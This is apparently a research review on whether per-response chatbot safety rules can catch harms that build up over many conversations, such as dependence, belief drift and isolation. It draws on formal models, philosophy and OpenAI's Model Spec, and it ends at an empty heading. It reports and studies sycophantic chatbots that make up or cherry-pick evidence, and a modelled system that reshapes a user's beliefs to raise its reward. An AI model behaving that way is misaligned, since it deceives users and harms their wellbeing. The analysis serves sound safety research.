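# Can per-response safety policies represent harms that only emerge across many interactions?

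## What per-response policies are and what they are said to miss

A per-response safety policy is a rule that judges each output of an AI chatbot by itself or together with the message that prompted it. Most published safety tests for chatbots likewise grade a single answer to a single prompt. This works well when one output contains the whole harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. A growing number of researchers argue that it works badly for harm that builds up over weeks of unremarkable conversation.

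Longitudinal harm is harm that results from a long series of exchanges and can't be located in any single response. Suppose a student talks to a chatbot every day for three months about coursework, a quarrel with a flatmate, and whether to drop a class. Every answer is polite and sympathetic, and a reviewer who read any one of them would pass it. By the end, she sees less of her friends and puts off small decisions until she has asked the chatbot. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar example to argue that conventional safety tests would miss such a pattern entirely. The chatbot may not be to blame, since she might have turned to it because she was already drifting away from her friends. If the chatbot did contribute, the harm would be longitudinal, because no one answer caused it.

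### How a policy reaches a response

A response is the model's output to one user message. A conversation is all the messages in a single chat. A history is the sequence of messages between one user and a system up to a given moment, across all conversations. The student's three months might contain ninety conversations and a few thousand responses, but they make up one history. When a model writes a response, it normally has the current conversation, but it has anything from earlier conversations only if the product includes a memory feature that carries it over.

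Company policy shapes a model's responses in several ways, the most visible of which is a model specification, a published description of how a company's models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such documents have become common among leading developers, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff use the Model Spec as a target for training and a standard for evaluation. The Model Spec contains hard rules, which no user can override, and defaults, which users can change. It describes the model and not the whole product, so it doesn't cover memory, monitoring or enforcement. One reason OpenAI gives for writing detailed rules is that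 a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, which is also true of the student's chatbot.

Developers then have to train the model to follow the written rules. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate responses, and training makes responses like the ones they prefer more likely. Anthropic says it uses a mixture of such preference data and material that its staff generate from their own ideas about the model's character. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that raters choose the better response before any consequence has arrived. Raters tend to favour agreement and reassurance. Regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up weeks later, when it is very hard to tell which of several thousand responses contributed to it, a difficulty machine learning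 researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Letting raters read the conversation so far helps only to a limited extent, because they are still rating one response. These problems don't make training for long-run outcomes impossible, and Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a mode that attempts it. They acknowledge that the delayed measurements it would need are costly to collect and hard to turn into a training signal.

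The last route operates while people are using the product. A moderation classifier is a program that scores a message or conversation for each category of harm and flags scores above a threshold. Anthropic runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on its Claude.ai service, and a positive result brings up a banner with helplines. This classifier scans active conversations, so current practice is already not strictly per-response. But it is meant to detect moments when the user needs help, so it would not flag three months of conversations in which no such moment occurred.

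The alternative is a history-dependent policy, a rule that evaluates each response together with the earlier history or a summary of it. Suppose the chatbot tells the student that staying in tonight is a perfectly good choice. A per-response policy has no basis for rejecting this, but a history-dependent policy could allow it on the first evening and reject it on the fortieth.

### Time scales and candidate harms

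A single response, a long conversation and a long period of use are three different time scales. Critics of per-response testing often conflate the last two.

There is good evidence that chatbots behave differently late in a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark run on 26 models, also collected 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the opening exchange was clean and the first violation came later. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky single messages but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. For Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. The multi-turn test also graded more aspects of behaviour, so length alone does not explain the gap.

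These findings count against tests that grade only the first reply. They are much weaker evidence against per-response policies, because a violation at the fourth turn still occurs in a single response, and a rule that checked every response could catch it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) presents a harder case, using conversations between chatbots and simulated users with various psychological vulnerabilities. Many of the conversations gradually became more concerning without any one catastrophic reply, and the paper concludes that filters for single responses largely cannot detect this kind of harm.

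There is far less evidence about use over months, even in data well suited to studying relationships with chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chat histories donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the histories spanned 92 days on average, but the median was a tenth of a day, so half covered no more than two or three hours.

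Four longitudinal harms recur in this literature. They are candidates, since it remains open how often chatbots cause any of them.

Emotional dependence is a felt need for the chatbot, with distress when it is unavailable. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Turning to a chatbot for comfort is not yet dependence. Nguyen and colleagues use "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy.

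In belief drift, a user moves gradually towards a false belief while the chatbot agrees at each step. This happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe during three weeks with ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots influence each other in delusional conversations. The dominant influence on the chatbot was its own earlier messages. Once it had affirmed an idea, it tended to keep affirming it. Some of the conversations seem to have started as role-play or fiction.

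Loss of skill occurs when a person's ability declines because the chatbot now does the work that used to exercise it. This is the least developed of the four. Ibrahim and colleagues write about a similar idea, "cognitive overreliance", but a person can habitually rely on a tool without losing the skill. Only testing the person without the chatbot would show whether the skill has declined.

The fourth is displacement of other people. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a chatbot may compete for a user's time and also make other people harder to put up with. Friendship involves misunderstanding and repair, and the user may get used to a companion that never requires either. This is plausible, but some evidence points the other way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which people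 felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, though the effect was momentary and researchers observed it over one week.

A chatbot might also harm a population without noticeably harming any one user, for instance if millions of people received the same slight slant on a public question and their opinions converged. Even a complete record of one user's conversations would not reveal this, so it is a separate subject from harm to one user over time.

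### The case against judging responses singly

Ibrahim and colleagues make the best-known version of the argument. They define interaction harms as gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated interaction, and they give three mechanisms. First, small effects can compound, as when slightly biased advice, repeated often enough, shapes how a manager hires. Second, sustained warmth can produce an attachment that no single warm reply would. Finally, some problematic behaviour appears only after several turns.

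The mechanisms are not equally difficult for per-response policies. Late-appearing behaviour is a problem for testing, for the reason already given. Slightly biased advice is flawed each time, so a sensitive enough per-response rule could in principle catch it. The warm reply is the hardest case because there may be nothing wrong with it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also object that existing tests assume one universal user and measure what a model does but not what happens to the person. On the second point, they concede that once experiments have tied a particular model behaviour to a particular effect on people, developers can go back to testing for that behaviour easily, one response at a time. For example, if chatbots that say they miss their users were found to make those users dependent, banning such statements would reduce a longitudinal harm without anyone checking a user's history. Per-response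 rules can therefore work as proxies, though how well they work is an empirical question.

Ifländer and colleagues make a stronger claim. In their taxonomy of emotional harms from AI, single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms are "qualitatively distinct", because the time scale determines what counts as a harm and whether the person can perceive it. A single-turn harm is a bad output, such as a careless answer to someone in crisis, and existing frameworks mostly cover it. Multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure to material that a reviewer might find acceptable piece by piece. Long-term harm changes the person's emotional judgement and expectations. The person may then be unable to report the harm, because the feelings that would have alerted them to it have also changed. On this view, asking users how they are doing is not enough to determine whether they have been harmed.

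The first boundary in this scheme is much clearer than the second, between multi-turn and long-term harms. The taxonomy's summary table puts those two in one column, and its examples of multi-turn harm include over-dependence, which is unlikely to develop within a single conversation. In another example, a recommendation system showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide. The exposure accumulated, but much of that content might have violated a rule about single items. The claim that long-term harms differ in kind rests on a philosophical account of emotion, and no measurement yet separates the tiers.

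Li and colleagues defend a more modest claim that is easier to accept. They warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. Safety in sustained use needs separate evidence. They also insist that a change in a user is not by itself a harm, since people often ask for advice because they want to change. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the bad outcome and show how it is connected with use.

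### Three questions in one

Asking whether per-response policies can "represent" longitudinal harm runs together three questions, and the answers may differ.

In one sense, a rule can easily state the harm. A company can write that its model must not encourage people to withdraw from their friends, and a reviewer can use that rule to catch a single response that advises someone to drop a friend. But the reviewer would pass the fortieth sympathetic answer if it matched the first word for word. Whether any rule confined to single responses could block the fortieth without also blocking the first is a question of logic. It is also unclear what standard a rule should apply. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on decision aids has a fairly clear mark of overreliance, which is that the person accepted a wrong output. Emotional support has no equivalent, and nobody has established how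 much of it from a machine is too much.

The harm is hard to detect from the available records. Nguyen and colleagues had annotators label 114 conversations, excluding pure role-play. They found behaviours relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and observable harm in 10.5% of the conversations. Openly available language models could recognise 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. But at least five in six of the conversations with a warning sign contained no visible harm, so flagging every sign would mostly produce false alarms, as far as transcripts can show. Transcripts can also miss harm. The student's chat history would not record the invitations she stopped answering unless she mentioned them, and it could not establish whether her use of the chatbot was a cause of her isolation or a response to it.

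A system can use earlier conversations to inform a response before the user sees it, but it may still be unable to act on a gradual harm in time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one, so that a request that would look ordinary alone can get a more careful answer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, which are dangers with an identifiable event to prevent. The student's case has no such event. There is nothing to notice in the second week, and the harm has largely happened by the twelfth. Any step in between, such as declining to make her decisions for her, would depend on a forecast that would sometimes be wrong about students who were simply getting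 useful help.

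## Theory: what a rule about single responses can and cannot express

A rule whose only input is the answer can't distinguish the student's first evening from her fortieth. How much this matters depends on how the harm accumulates. With a small model, it is easy to calculate how much worse a rule performs without the history.

### A threshold model

Suppose that every response has some influence on the user, which may be zero but is never negative. Write sᵢ for the influence of response i. Harm occurs when the influences of n responses add up to more than a threshold T:

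s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ > T

A per-response rule permits any response whose influence is at most a ceiling c. The rule is safe if no history of n permitted responses has a total influence above T, the threshold for harm. The largest total it permits is nc, which occurs when every response is at the ceiling. The rule is therefore safe if and only if c is at most T/n.

If the threshold is 10 and the history is 1,000 responses long, the highest safe ceiling is 0.01. A history with one response of influence 1 and 999 of influence zero has a total of only a tenth of the threshold, so it harms nobody. But the rule blocks the one influential response because its influence is 100 times the ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 1 would let that response through, but it would also let through a thousand like it, and eleven are enough to cause harm.

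A more elaborate per-response rule does no better. Whatever pattern of influence levels a rule permits, if it permits even one level above T/n, it permits every step of a harmful history, one that repeats that level n times. Adding the user's latest message as an input doesn't help if the same message can recur. The ceiling of T/n also falls as use continues. It is 0.001 at 10,000 responses, and if a history can be any length, only responses with no influence are safe.

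This result concerns what a ceiling can guarantee. Few real histories would consist of a thousand responses at the ceiling, and a company that knew what typical histories look like could reasonably choose a higher ceiling. It would then accept some harmful histories in return for fewer pointless refusals, since no ceiling in this model avoids both kinds of error.

### Adding a running total

If the rule also receives the total influence S of all earlier responses, it can permit a response of influence sᵢ exactly when S + sᵢ is at most T. This rule permits no harmful history, because every permitted response leaves the total at or below T. It also blocks no harmless history, because responses never reduce the total, so a history that ends at or below T was never above it. For example, the rule permits a response of influence 1 for a user whose total is 3 but blocks it for a user whose total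 is 9.5.

The earlier limit came from the information available to the rule, and giving the rule one more number removed it. The company would not need to keep the transcripts. A summary of the history is sufficient if any two histories with the same summary always require the same verdict, now and later. The running total is sufficient in this model, but if influence faded with time or took effect after a delay, the summary would also have to reflect timing.

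In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a general account of which policies a monitor can enforce. A monitor is a mechanism that checks another program's steps one at a time and stops the program when it is about to break the policy. The theory is materially the same if the monitor replaces the forbidden step with an acceptable one, so it also covers a filter that rewrites a chatbot's answer. The monitor's only memory is its current state, which it can change after each step. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and permits sending only in the first. A per-response policy amounts to a monitor with a single state, so it would have to either always permit sending or always forbid it.

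Schneider proves that monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this technical sense, is a policy whose violation has happened by some particular step and cannot be undone afterwards. The threshold policy qualifies, because the violation happens when the total passes T. Basin et al. (2012) note that history-based data access rules also qualify.

Some natural policies on dependence would fail this test. For example, a policy might require that a user who depends on the chatbot eventually be able to manage without it. A monitor could never establish a violation, because the user could still recover later, however bad the history looks. Adding a deadline solves this. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared resource, where a monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time but not the rule that nobody waits forever. A company that wants to enforce a policy against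 a gradual harm must choose a measurable limit, even if the harm has no obvious one.

A stricter policy always enforces a weaker one, and in the extreme case, a chatbot that never answers satisfies every safety property. But Schneider warns that a stricter policy may also forbid runs that violate nothing. The ceiling of 0.01 forbids such runs.

### A field that keeps such accounts

Privacy researchers have solved a similar problem. Differential privacy is a method of answering statistical questions about a group while revealing little about any one member. The data holder adds random noise to each answer, so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε measures the query's privacy loss.

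Many noisy answers about overlapping groups can together reveal a great deal about a person, even if each answer reveals almost nothing. Under basic composition, k queries that each have a privacy loss of ε have a total loss of at most kε, because the factors e^ε multiply. With a loss of 0.1 per query and a total limit of 1, the data holder answers ten queries and refuses the eleventh. The eleventh query may be harmless in itself, and the data holder would have answered it had it come first. More refined theorems give smaller totals for long series of queries, but they still count the loss over the whole series.

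The comparison is only partly encouraging. Privacy researchers started with a definition of privacy loss that let them prove how losses combine, and the data holder controls the loss from each answer by choosing how much noise to add. Nobody can choose or measure the influence of a sympathetic reply in this way. Research on emotional dependence or loss of skill has no unit that provably adds up, so a chatbot company keeping a running total could only add up estimates.

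A budget also covers only the queries recorded under it. Two hospitals with records on the same patient can each stay within budget and still reveal more together than either intended.

### What the history leaves out

Chatbot companies would face the same problem. Suppose the student uses chatbots from two companies, and each chatbot has a total influence of 6 on her. Her true total is 12, which is over the threshold of 10, but each company records only 6.

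The effect of a reply on her also depends on events offline. If her flatmate moves out, the same reply may affect her more than it did a month earlier, whether or not she mentions the move.

A history of conversations doesn't contain the user's actual condition. Suppose two students have word-for-word identical histories with a total of 8. One has a threshold of 5 and has already come to harm, while the other has a threshold of 20 and is fine. Any rule based only on the history must treat them alike, however detailed its summary. A company could set the rule's threshold low enough to protect its most vulnerable users, but it would then refuse harmless help to many others. Telling the two students apart would require information from outside the conversations, such as answers to a questionnaire.

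### Properties of many histories

Some requirements on a model's behavior can't be checked from one history, even a complete one. For example, a policy might require a chatbot to often suggest other sources of help to lonely users. One version requires at least one such suggestion in every fifty responses within each history, which a rule with a counter could enforce. Another requires suggestions in at least a fifth of all conversations about loneliness. A single conversation without a suggestion neither meets nor violates this second requirement, because compliance depends on all the other conversations.

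*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the vocabulary for this difference. A trace is the record of one run of a system. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all of the system's traces together. In one of the paper's examples, requiring the mean response time within each run to be under a second is a trace property, while requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is a hyperproperty. The second policy allows a very slow run if such runs are rare enough.

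Policies that compare one run with another are also hyperproperties. A standard example in security is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. A similar policy for a chatbot would require that its assessment of a business plan not depend on whether the user sounds proud of the plan. A single favourable assessment can't show a violation, since the plan may be good. A tester can find a violation by submitting the same plan twice, once proudly and once doubtfully, and comparing the assessments.

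The causal question about longitudinal harm is similar. The chatbot contributed to the student's isolation only if she would have been less isolated without it, or with a different version of it. Answering it requires comparing her actual history with one that never happened, and her transcripts record only the actual one.

A developer can still measure such properties by sampling many conversations, and retrain the model if the results are poor. But a target averaged over all users can leave individual users poorly protected. A model could meet the one-fifth target by often suggesting other help to new users and never suggesting it to the heaviest users, who may need it most. Applying the target to each user's history would be safer.

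Adding filters can also increase harm. Removing possible runs from a system never breaks a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If only the third option remains, the system always reveals the secret. Similarly, a cautious filter that removed most replies about mental health might also remove most suggestions to call a friend.

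### Can a series be wrong if no step is?

The threshold model assumes that a response with no noticeable effect can be objectionable because of the series it belongs to. Philosophers have argued about this assumption for decades, usually with an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn that victim's switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns all thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet none of these "harmless torturers" makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

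A chatbot that sends a thousand replies to one user is closer to Parfit's Bad Old Days, where one torturer causes all of a victim's tiny increases in pain, than to his Harmless Torturers, where each increase comes from a different torturer. A single company is responsible for all the replies, so one can object to the series without judging any single reply. A per-response policy treats the chatbot like the Harmless Torturers, because it assesses each reply as though somebody else had sent all the others.

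This makes the chatbot case easier than many that philosophers discuss. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, examines harm from many acts that nobody intentionally coordinates, such as the house purchases that gentrify a district. In these cases, no agent seems responsible for the whole outcome. This problem does not arise with one company's chatbot, but it may return when a student divides her time between several companies' chatbots. Kahn also describes compound cases, in which harm requires several different kinds of factor. The student's isolation could be such a case, with the chatbot, the quarrel and exam pressure all contributing.

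Parfit answers that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He also believes that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. If it could not, and "no worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then the pain after a thousand unnoticeable steps would be no worse than at the start, which is hard to accept.

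Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to do without a special principle about sets. Many cumulative harms have a trigger. If a shop orders another 25 chickens after every 25 sales, each purchase has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so its expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. Kagan argues that a trigger must exist even where none is apparent. If the torture machine's victim says he is not in pain at setting 0 and says he is at setting 1,000, his answer must change between two neighbouring settings, and the difference between those two is noticeable. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects the general claim. She holds that in some cases one act has no chance of making a difference, and that in others the chance is too small to matter in practice.

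*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) gives a short proof that doesn't depend on what the victim would notice. Someone draws a number from 0 to 999 at random and can run the machine either at that level or one level higher. Suppose that one level higher is never worse for the victim, and that an act is permissible if it leaves the victim no worse off whatever the draw. Then the higher option is permissible, and presumably no worse for the victim. But both options give the same chances of levels 1 to 999. They differ only in that the lower option includes a chance of level 0, which causes no discomfort, while the higher one includes an equal chance of level 1,000, which causes horrible discomfort. The higher option is plainly worse, so the two suppositions can't both be true.

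Elga's argument rebuts the excuse that every step was harmless without identifying the step that did the damage, and a history-dependent policy needs no more than that. Philosophers still disagree about how to explain the wrong. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, for instance, argues that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if merely taking part has no moral weight of its own.

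Of these views, Kagan's is the most useful to a defender of per-response rules, because it assigns an expected harm to every response. Suppose the company knows only that a user's total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A response of influence 1 then has a one in ten chance of taking her past the threshold. A per-response rule could count a tenth of the eventual harm against the response and permit it if its benefits are greater. Such a rule couldn't guarantee that she stays below the threshold, but it would produce far fewer senseless refusals than a ceiling of 0.01.

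Using the average expected harm, however, makes sense only when the running total is unknown. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens could buy the 67th without causing any harm. A company that stores its users' histories has similar knowledge. If it assigns the average expected harm to every user, it overestimates the risk for a new user and underestimates it for a user whose total is already 9.5.

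In another of Parfit's cases, which is harder to settle, only one torturer comes to work. His victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and he turns the switch once, which makes their pain unnoticeably worse. Parfit is inclined to think he acts wrongly but admits that many people disagree. The same doubt applies to a single reply to someone whose isolation is almost entirely due to other causes.

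### Training on immediate ratings

Filters act on finished responses, but most of a model's behaviour comes from training. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for training that focuses on people's immediate preferences and gives too little weight to later consequences. They contrast benefits that ratings easily capture, such as relief from loneliness, with risks that are harder to capture, such as later withdrawal from other people. They do not present training as the only cause of these risks, and they cite evidence of lasting benefits for some users.

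In the threshold model, a reply's score does not account for its influence. If warmth raises both, training for a higher score will also increase influence, even though nobody intended it. Commercial incentives can have the same effect. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user.

Asking for a rating later would not necessarily help, because the chatbot may have changed the person by then. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, determines how the person scores each of the system's actions, and those actions can change that state.

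Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he scores it −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later theory +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores over three or more steps will convert him, despite his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

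A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create another. In a second example, clickbait scores high immediately but later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They conclude that changing the horizon can't reliably remove the incentive to influence people in ways those people would not want.

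This complicates Anderson and colleagues' proposal for a mode trained on long-run well-being. If success were measured by the student's satisfaction after three months, a chatbot could score well by making her content with fewer friends. Some of the outcomes they suggest, such as more accurate beliefs, are less vulnerable to this problem because one can check them against the world.

Someone also has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find serious problems with each. Judging by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If someone at first endorses unhealthy thought patterns, a therapy chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the person would later have questioned them. Judging by final preferences gives the system an incentive to shape them. Carroll and colleagues liken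 this to standard training from human feedback, where flattery can improve the rating. Their own proposal requires that, in every state the person might reach, the person would prefer having the system to not having it. In some of their examples, only a system that does nothing meets this requirement.

A history-dependent rule has the same difficulty. Its running total is useful only if it counts unwelcome influence and leaves out changes the user wanted, and the student may judge the same change differently in week twelve than in week one.

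### How agreement produces false certainty

Training on immediate ratings predictably produces sycophancy, a bias towards agreeing with users and validating their opinions. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could mislead an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires whenever she receives new evidence.

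In their model, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a three-in-five chance of supporting the truth and a two-in-five chance of supporting the falsehood.
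3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes evidence up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A parameter π gives the probability that the chatbot answers sycophantically in any one round.

With these settings, each report for the falsehood multiplies the odds she assigns to it by 1.5, and each report for the truth divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes twelve more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. This is another threshold model, but here she and the chatbot influence each other. As she grows more confident in the falsehood, she states it more often, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it without ever aiming to convince her of anything.

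Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with sycophancy and reached one half when every answer was sycophantic, because the user then became certain of whichever opinion she happened to state first. False information alone does not explain the spirals, since a chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled her less often than the sycophantic one at every level above zero.

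They then tested two remedies: preventing the chatbot from saying anything false, and warning the user that it may be sycophantic. As the conversation proceeds, the warned user estimates how sycophantic the chatbot is and discounts its reports accordingly.

| Chatbot | User | Levels of π at which spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Can make up evidence | Unaware of sycophancy | 0.1 and above |
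| Reports only true evidence | Unaware of sycophancy | 0.1 and above |
| Can make up evidence | Warned | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Reports only true evidence | Warned | 0.2 and above |

Both remedies reduced the number of spirals, but neither eliminated them. The truthful chatbot could still cause spirals because it could choose which of its two pieces of evidence to present. When the user states the falsehood, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can do so 64% of the time, because it needs only one of its two pieces of evidence to support the falsehood.

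Warned users did well against a very sycophantic chatbot because the pattern was obvious. They did worse when the chatbot was sycophantic only some of the time, because it still seemed worth listening to. A sycophantic chatbot that selected true statements misled warned users more than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect statistically.

The simulation establishes that careful reasoning does not fully protect a user whose only source is a sycophantic chatbot. It can't show how often people spiral in real life, where they can also look things up and talk to friends. The simulated chatbot also has no memory, so the simulation leaves out real chatbots' tendency to keep affirming what they have already affirmed.

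### Is "do not flatter" enough?

This model offers some support for per-response rules. Its impartial chatbot almost never produces a spiral, even though it keeps no history or running total. If sycophancy drives the accumulation, a rule against sycophancy in each response should prevent it. Chandra and colleagues also recommend tackling sycophancy directly.

Real conversations give the argument some support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. In one case, the chatbot told the user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. A reviewer could reject that message without reading the earlier conversation. The logs are of delusional spirals, so the percentage doesn't measure ordinary use, but it suggests that a per-response rule could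 have removed much of the material in such cases.

The reply is therefore strong for belief drift, but the rule is harder to carry out than it sounds. It would have to work almost every time, because even a π of 0.1 made spirals significantly more common. It would also be difficult to check. When the truthful sycophant reports a true piece of evidence, an impartial chatbot might have reported the same one, so no reviewer can identify the flattery from that response alone. Although the rule applies to single responses, reviewers would have to compare many to test whether a model follows it, for instance by comparing the answers to users who ask the same question and lean in opposite directions.

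A rule against flattery would also have to define it. The same study of chat logs classes reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, as a form of sycophancy, and found them in 36.3% of messages. But restating someone's point can also be a sign of good listening. Banning these summaries would remove some useful replies, while exempting them would leave a good deal of validation in place.

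The reply is much weaker against the other longitudinal harms. A very low ceiling on flattery is tolerable because flattery has little value. But the quality that makes a response comforting may also make the user return to the chatbot instead of turning to a friend. Loss of skill doesn't require flattery either, since a correct and candid answer to a coursework question can replace the practice a student needed. A per-response rule could make the chatbot ask her to try the problem first, but the chatbot would then ask the same of a student who has practised for weeks and only wants to check one answer.

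## Documents: how published model specifications treat harm over time

A company's model specification can forbid a gradual harm even if no filter could enforce the ban, so the limits of the threshold model don't determine what it can contain. Readers can assess any such rule by asking what it is used to judge, what information the model needs to follow it, and whether a reviewer could find a breach in a single response.

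OpenAI's Model Spec suits this kind of reading because OpenAI publishes dated versions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the two latest versions, counts eight since May 2024, the newest dated 29 October 2026. Each rule has a level of authority, from the highest, "root", which nothing in a conversation can override, to the lowest, "guideline", which gives way when the context suggests that the user wants something else. Many rules come with sample exchanges that set an acceptable answer beside a violation to show how OpenAI expects the wording to apply.

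### The rule on real-world ties

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties". The section has root authority, so a developer building a companion app can't instruct OpenAI's models to ignore it. Its main rule forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for meaningful contact with other people. This bans a longitudinal harm, because a relationship develops over many exchanges and whether it breaks the rule depends on its effect on the rest of the user's life. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the section more cautiously, as discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. On that description, a reviewer would judge each reply by its likely contribution, much as Kagan assigns an expected harm to a single purchase.

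Under two narrower rules in the same section, the chatbot should help users make their own life decisions instead of deciding for them, and it may not escalate emotional closeness unprompted, for example by flirting first.

All four sample exchanges consist of one message and one reply. One user says they are developing romantic feelings for the chatbot, another wants to give up on their friends, a third may break up with a boyfriend, and a fourth feels lonely tonight. In each case the violation is obvious from the reply, even to a reviewer who knows nothing about the user's history. For example, one reply assures the user that the chatbot sees them as other people never could, and another suggests relying on the chatbot because people let you down.

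The acceptable answers show more about the rule's limits. The recommended reply to the lonely user expresses sympathy, offers to talk about whatever is on the user's mind or something else, and asks what would help most, but it doesn't mention other people. That is reasonable for someone having one bad evening, but the student from the earlier example could receive the same reply forty evenings in a row, and each time it would match OpenAI's example of good behaviour.

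The recommended reply about romantic feelings comes closer to addressing harm over time. The chatbot explains that closeness is natural after many meaningful conversations, and that the feelings are fine if they don't affect the user's relationships or lead to withdrawal from what matters in life. That condition is the right test for displacement. The chatbot leaves the user to apply it, which is reasonable because the user, unlike the chatbot, knows how often they see their friends. However, if Ifländer and colleagues are right that long-term emotional harm also changes the feelings that would have revealed it, the people most affected will be the worst at applying the test.

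In its account of how it writes the document, OpenAI explains that the examples are short because they are meant to mark a boundary clearly, not to simulate a full conversation. Their length therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cares only about single replies, and the 2025 version also contains examples that depend on several responses or on the passage of time. In one, a user asks the chatbot to score a mathematical proof by a student called Mike, then the same proof by a student called Maria. Giving Mike 5 and Maria 4.5 is a violation, although either score might be acceptable alone. In another, the chatbot watches through a camera as someone walks away from a lit stove. It should say nothing at first and speak up once the pan is giving off dark smoke.

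OpenAI could therefore have written an example in which a user sends the same message about being lonely on the first evening and on the fortieth, and the recommended reply differs. The stove example suggests why this would be difficult. Almost everyone would accept smoke as a reason to interrupt, but nobody has identified an equivalent sign for a student who is gradually seeing less of her friends.

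### Rules that one reply can break

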